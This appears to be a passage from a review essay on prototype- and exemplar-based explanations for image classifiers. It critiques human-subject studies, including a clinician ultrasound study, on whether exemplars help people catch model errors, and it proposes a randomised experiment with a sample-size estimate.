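*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how Kim and colleagues asked their questions. People differ widely when they put fine-grained numbers on vague concepts. The display also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, so participants did not follow how the model reached its answer. Better questions might therefore have shown prototypes to be more useful, but Kim and colleagues simplified the display because pilot participants found the full ProtoTree explanation overwhelming.

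Studies with professionals are rarer still. Of the 26 medical studies with explicit explanations that Le and colleagues surveyed, only two tested the explanations with people. One had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. The other, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head.

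The clinicians worked through 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They first gave their own estimates, then saw the model's estimates, and finally saw its explanations as well. The model was a version of ProtoPNet, so the prototypes in its explanations were ones it had used to make its estimates. It had 65 prototypes, too many to show, so Nicolson and colleagues removed weak connections and trained it further. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

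The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations. The second improvement was not significant. Six clinicians improved with the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one of them by 4.6 days. These ten changes give a 95% confidence interval for the average effect that runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. Ten people were therefore too few to tell whether the explanations helped.

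The fixed order of the stages is also a problem. The clinicians saw the explanations last, after doing the task twice, so even a clear improvement might have come from practice.

Clinicians who called the explanations helpful had generally improved (their agreement correlated with the change in error at −0.74). Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues asked beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Several clinicians found the matches confusing. One could not understand why some prototypes came from pregnancies at a completely different stage, and another complained that the marked regions were unrelated to the test image.

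### Do convincing exemplars hide errors?

The main danger is that people accept a wrong answer because the pictures beside it look right. Showing only images from the predicted class, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, can make this more likely, because the images may fail to support a wrong label but never show the correct alternative. ProtoAttend may choose exemplars from any class, but even when its prediction is wrong, it seems to put most of the weight on exemplars from the predicted class.

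Several experiments suggest that the danger is real. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes a test by Kenny and colleagues in which people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. Those who saw nearest neighbours, which were looked up post hoc, considered the network's mistakes "less incorrect" than those who saw none, but judgements of correct readings did not change.

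Marking the matching region may add to the effect. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), people saw the nearest neighbour and then rated their agreement with a label on a five-point scale. For one group of ambiguous images, a box around the relevant region raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04.

People believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, but we don't know whether the prototypes made them more credulous or whether they would have believed about half of the wrong predictions anyway. Kim and colleagues had no group without explanations, because a prediction without a name or an explanation would have given people nothing to judge.

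Other experiments suggest the opposite. On adversarial ImageNet images, where every label was wrong, people who saw neighbours gave the right answer 75.07% of the time, about four percentage points more often than people who saw only confidence scores. *CoProNN* (2024) describes a method that explains a trained model's answers with nearest neighbours that represent concepts. In its study, participants judged ten species predictions, two of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong predictions 23.53% of the time with explanations and 29.27% without.

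The percentages are consistent with groups of 34 and 41 people accepting 16 of 68 and 24 of 82 wrong suggestions. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, yet the paper concludes that the explanations enable people to identify wrong predictions.

Nicolson and colleagues also found that adding explanations did not significantly increase reliance on the model. They counted over-reliance when clinicians moved towards a model estimate that was worse than their own, and under-reliance when they failed to move towards a better one. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

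The results conflict less if one considers whether viewers can tell the classes apart. Anyone can tell a lorikeet from a bee-eater when they see both, so similar images expose the classifier's mistake. But two similar dog breeds look the same to a lay person, who then takes the resemblance as confirmation. If this is right, exemplars help least on difficult tasks, where people need the most help. A display for those tasks would have to highlight the differences that matter or show the alternative classes.

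*PCNN* (2023), later work from the same group as Nguyen and colleagues' study, compares two displays of five stored bird photographs. In one, all five come from the predicted species, a format that Taesiri and colleagues also used in 2022. In the other, each comes from a different likely species. The label comes from a classifier combined with a network that compares images, so comparison with other birds contributes to the decision. Each participant judged 30 photographs, drawn from 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions. According to the paper's full title, showing several likely classes improves people's accuracy.

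This is encouraging for Memory Wrap's counterexamples, which also come from classes the network considered. But images from other classes don't always help. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) summarises a test by Cai and colleagues in which example-based explanations mattered only when the system made a mistake. Ordinary examples improved people's understanding of what the system could do, but comparisons with another class did not.

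The closest images may not be the best ones to show, either. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) argues that non-experts need examples that are clear and typical of their class more than examples that are near the input. It also cites earlier work in case-based reasoning, which found that cases near the boundary between two classes are often more informative to people than the closest ones. But a faithful display has to show the images that produced the decision, whether or not they are good teaching examples.

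### How many pictures people can use

The ProtoAttend paper cites a 1956 paper by George Miller in support of short lists of exemplars. Miller discussed how many items people can repeat after hearing a list once, and how many levels of a single quality, such as loudness, they can tell apart. The number was about seven in many cases. Neither task is much like looking at exemplars, which stay on the screen, so a viewer can compare the input with each one in turn without having to remember any of them.

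Miller also pointed out that people group items into larger units. Ten nearly identical boots may take hardly more effort than one, while three very different skin lesions may take a lot. The paper is a reasonable source for the general idea that people have limits, but a designer can't use it to decide whether to show three pictures or ten.

Studies of visual explanations hint at how much effort exemplars take to read. Participants in Kim and colleagues' ProtoPNet studies needed 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as those who judged heatmaps. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps to reach a decision, and after the pilot studies, Kim and colleagues asked participants to judge only the last two. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, adding four prototypes raised the average time per image from 17.2 to 19.6 seconds, but the increase was not significant. This could be because four prototypes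 are easy to take in or because some clinicians hardly looked at them.

The experiments described here used between one and ten images or parts, but none varied the number while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues mention that Ramaswamy and colleagues used their method to look for the ideal complexity of explanations made of named concepts, but people read a list of concepts differently from a row of photographs. Le and colleagues call it an open question how few prototypes are enough for large medical scans, and suggest varying the number and recording accuracy, redundancy, cost and clinicians' ratings.

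There are arguments for showing few exemplars and for showing many. ProtoAttend's raters gave 3.97 out of 5 to a single random image of the right class, so the first picture may provide most of the benefit. But a single picture can't show disagreement among the exemplars. In Memory Wrap, a counterexample is often present but not ranked first, so a display of only the top exemplar would hide that warning. A display of ten might include it, but a hurried viewer could miss it among the other nine.

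### A study that would test the method

A useful experiment would ask people to find errors, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and would compare the exemplars with random images of the same classes. It could go as follows:

1. Choose a task that lay people find difficult but not hopeless, such as telling apart bird species with visible differences. With frogs and trucks, nobody needs the exemplars.
2. Train ProtoAttend with sparsemax and no entropy penalty, so that many decisions have at least ten exemplars. Use only those decisions. Displays of one, three and ten pictures can then explain the same predictions by the same model.
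3. Select equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. People would otherwise see too few errors for the study to measure how well they catch them.
4. Assign each participant at random to one of seven groups. One group sees only the input and the label. Three groups see one, three or ten exemplars, starting with the largest weight. Three more see one, three or ten random images.
5. Match the random images to the exemplars by label. If the exemplars are two sparrows and a finch, the control shows two random sparrows and a random finch. Any remaining difference then comes from the choice of particular images.
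6. Ask each participant to accept or reject 30 predictions, and record the time taken. Hide the attention weights in every group, because random images have none.

The main result would be the share of correct predictions that people accept minus the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Also reporting the two shares separately would show when a display merely makes people more trusting. Fixing the analysis in advance would make sense too, because seven groups allow many comparisons and some will look significant by chance.

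The study would need more people than most of those above. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of errors people accept, with a probability of 80%, would take about 384 judgements of wrong predictions per group if the judgements were independent. But one person's judgements are correlated, because some people accept nearly everything. With a correlation of 0.1 and 15 wrong predictions per person, each group would need about 920 judgements, which means 62 people per group and 434 in all. This is affordable, since Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a heatmap study with 50 participants. At that rate, 434 people would cost about $600, or perhaps twice as much if exemplars take longer to study.

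Replacing the participants with AI models would be cheaper still, but may miss the exemplars' effect on people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests multimodal language models as substitutes for people in studies of explanations. One human experiment it uses for comparison, by Chen and colleagues, covered text and tabular data and found that examples were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance. In the text task, the AI substitutes were so accurate without advice that they had little room to improve. When a substitute already knows the answer, its response doesn't show whether an exemplar would mislead a person who doesn't.

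A second part of the study could test whether people learn how the model behaves. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) offers a suitable design. Its participants saw photographs and said whether each was about baseball, then whether a classifier would call it baseball. One group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours in two of the three blocks of 20 trials. The classifier was right about 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so someone who recognised baseball perfectly and assumed the classifier did too would predict 14 of its answers correctly. Exemplars teach people something about the classifier only if they help people score above 14.

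If the random images work as well as the exemplars, a designer could help people judge labels without sparsemax attention, by showing every user a few typical pictures of the predicted class. If the exemplars work better, the next step is to repeat the test with the people who will use the system and report each person's results, because the clinicians' average hid large individual gains and losses.
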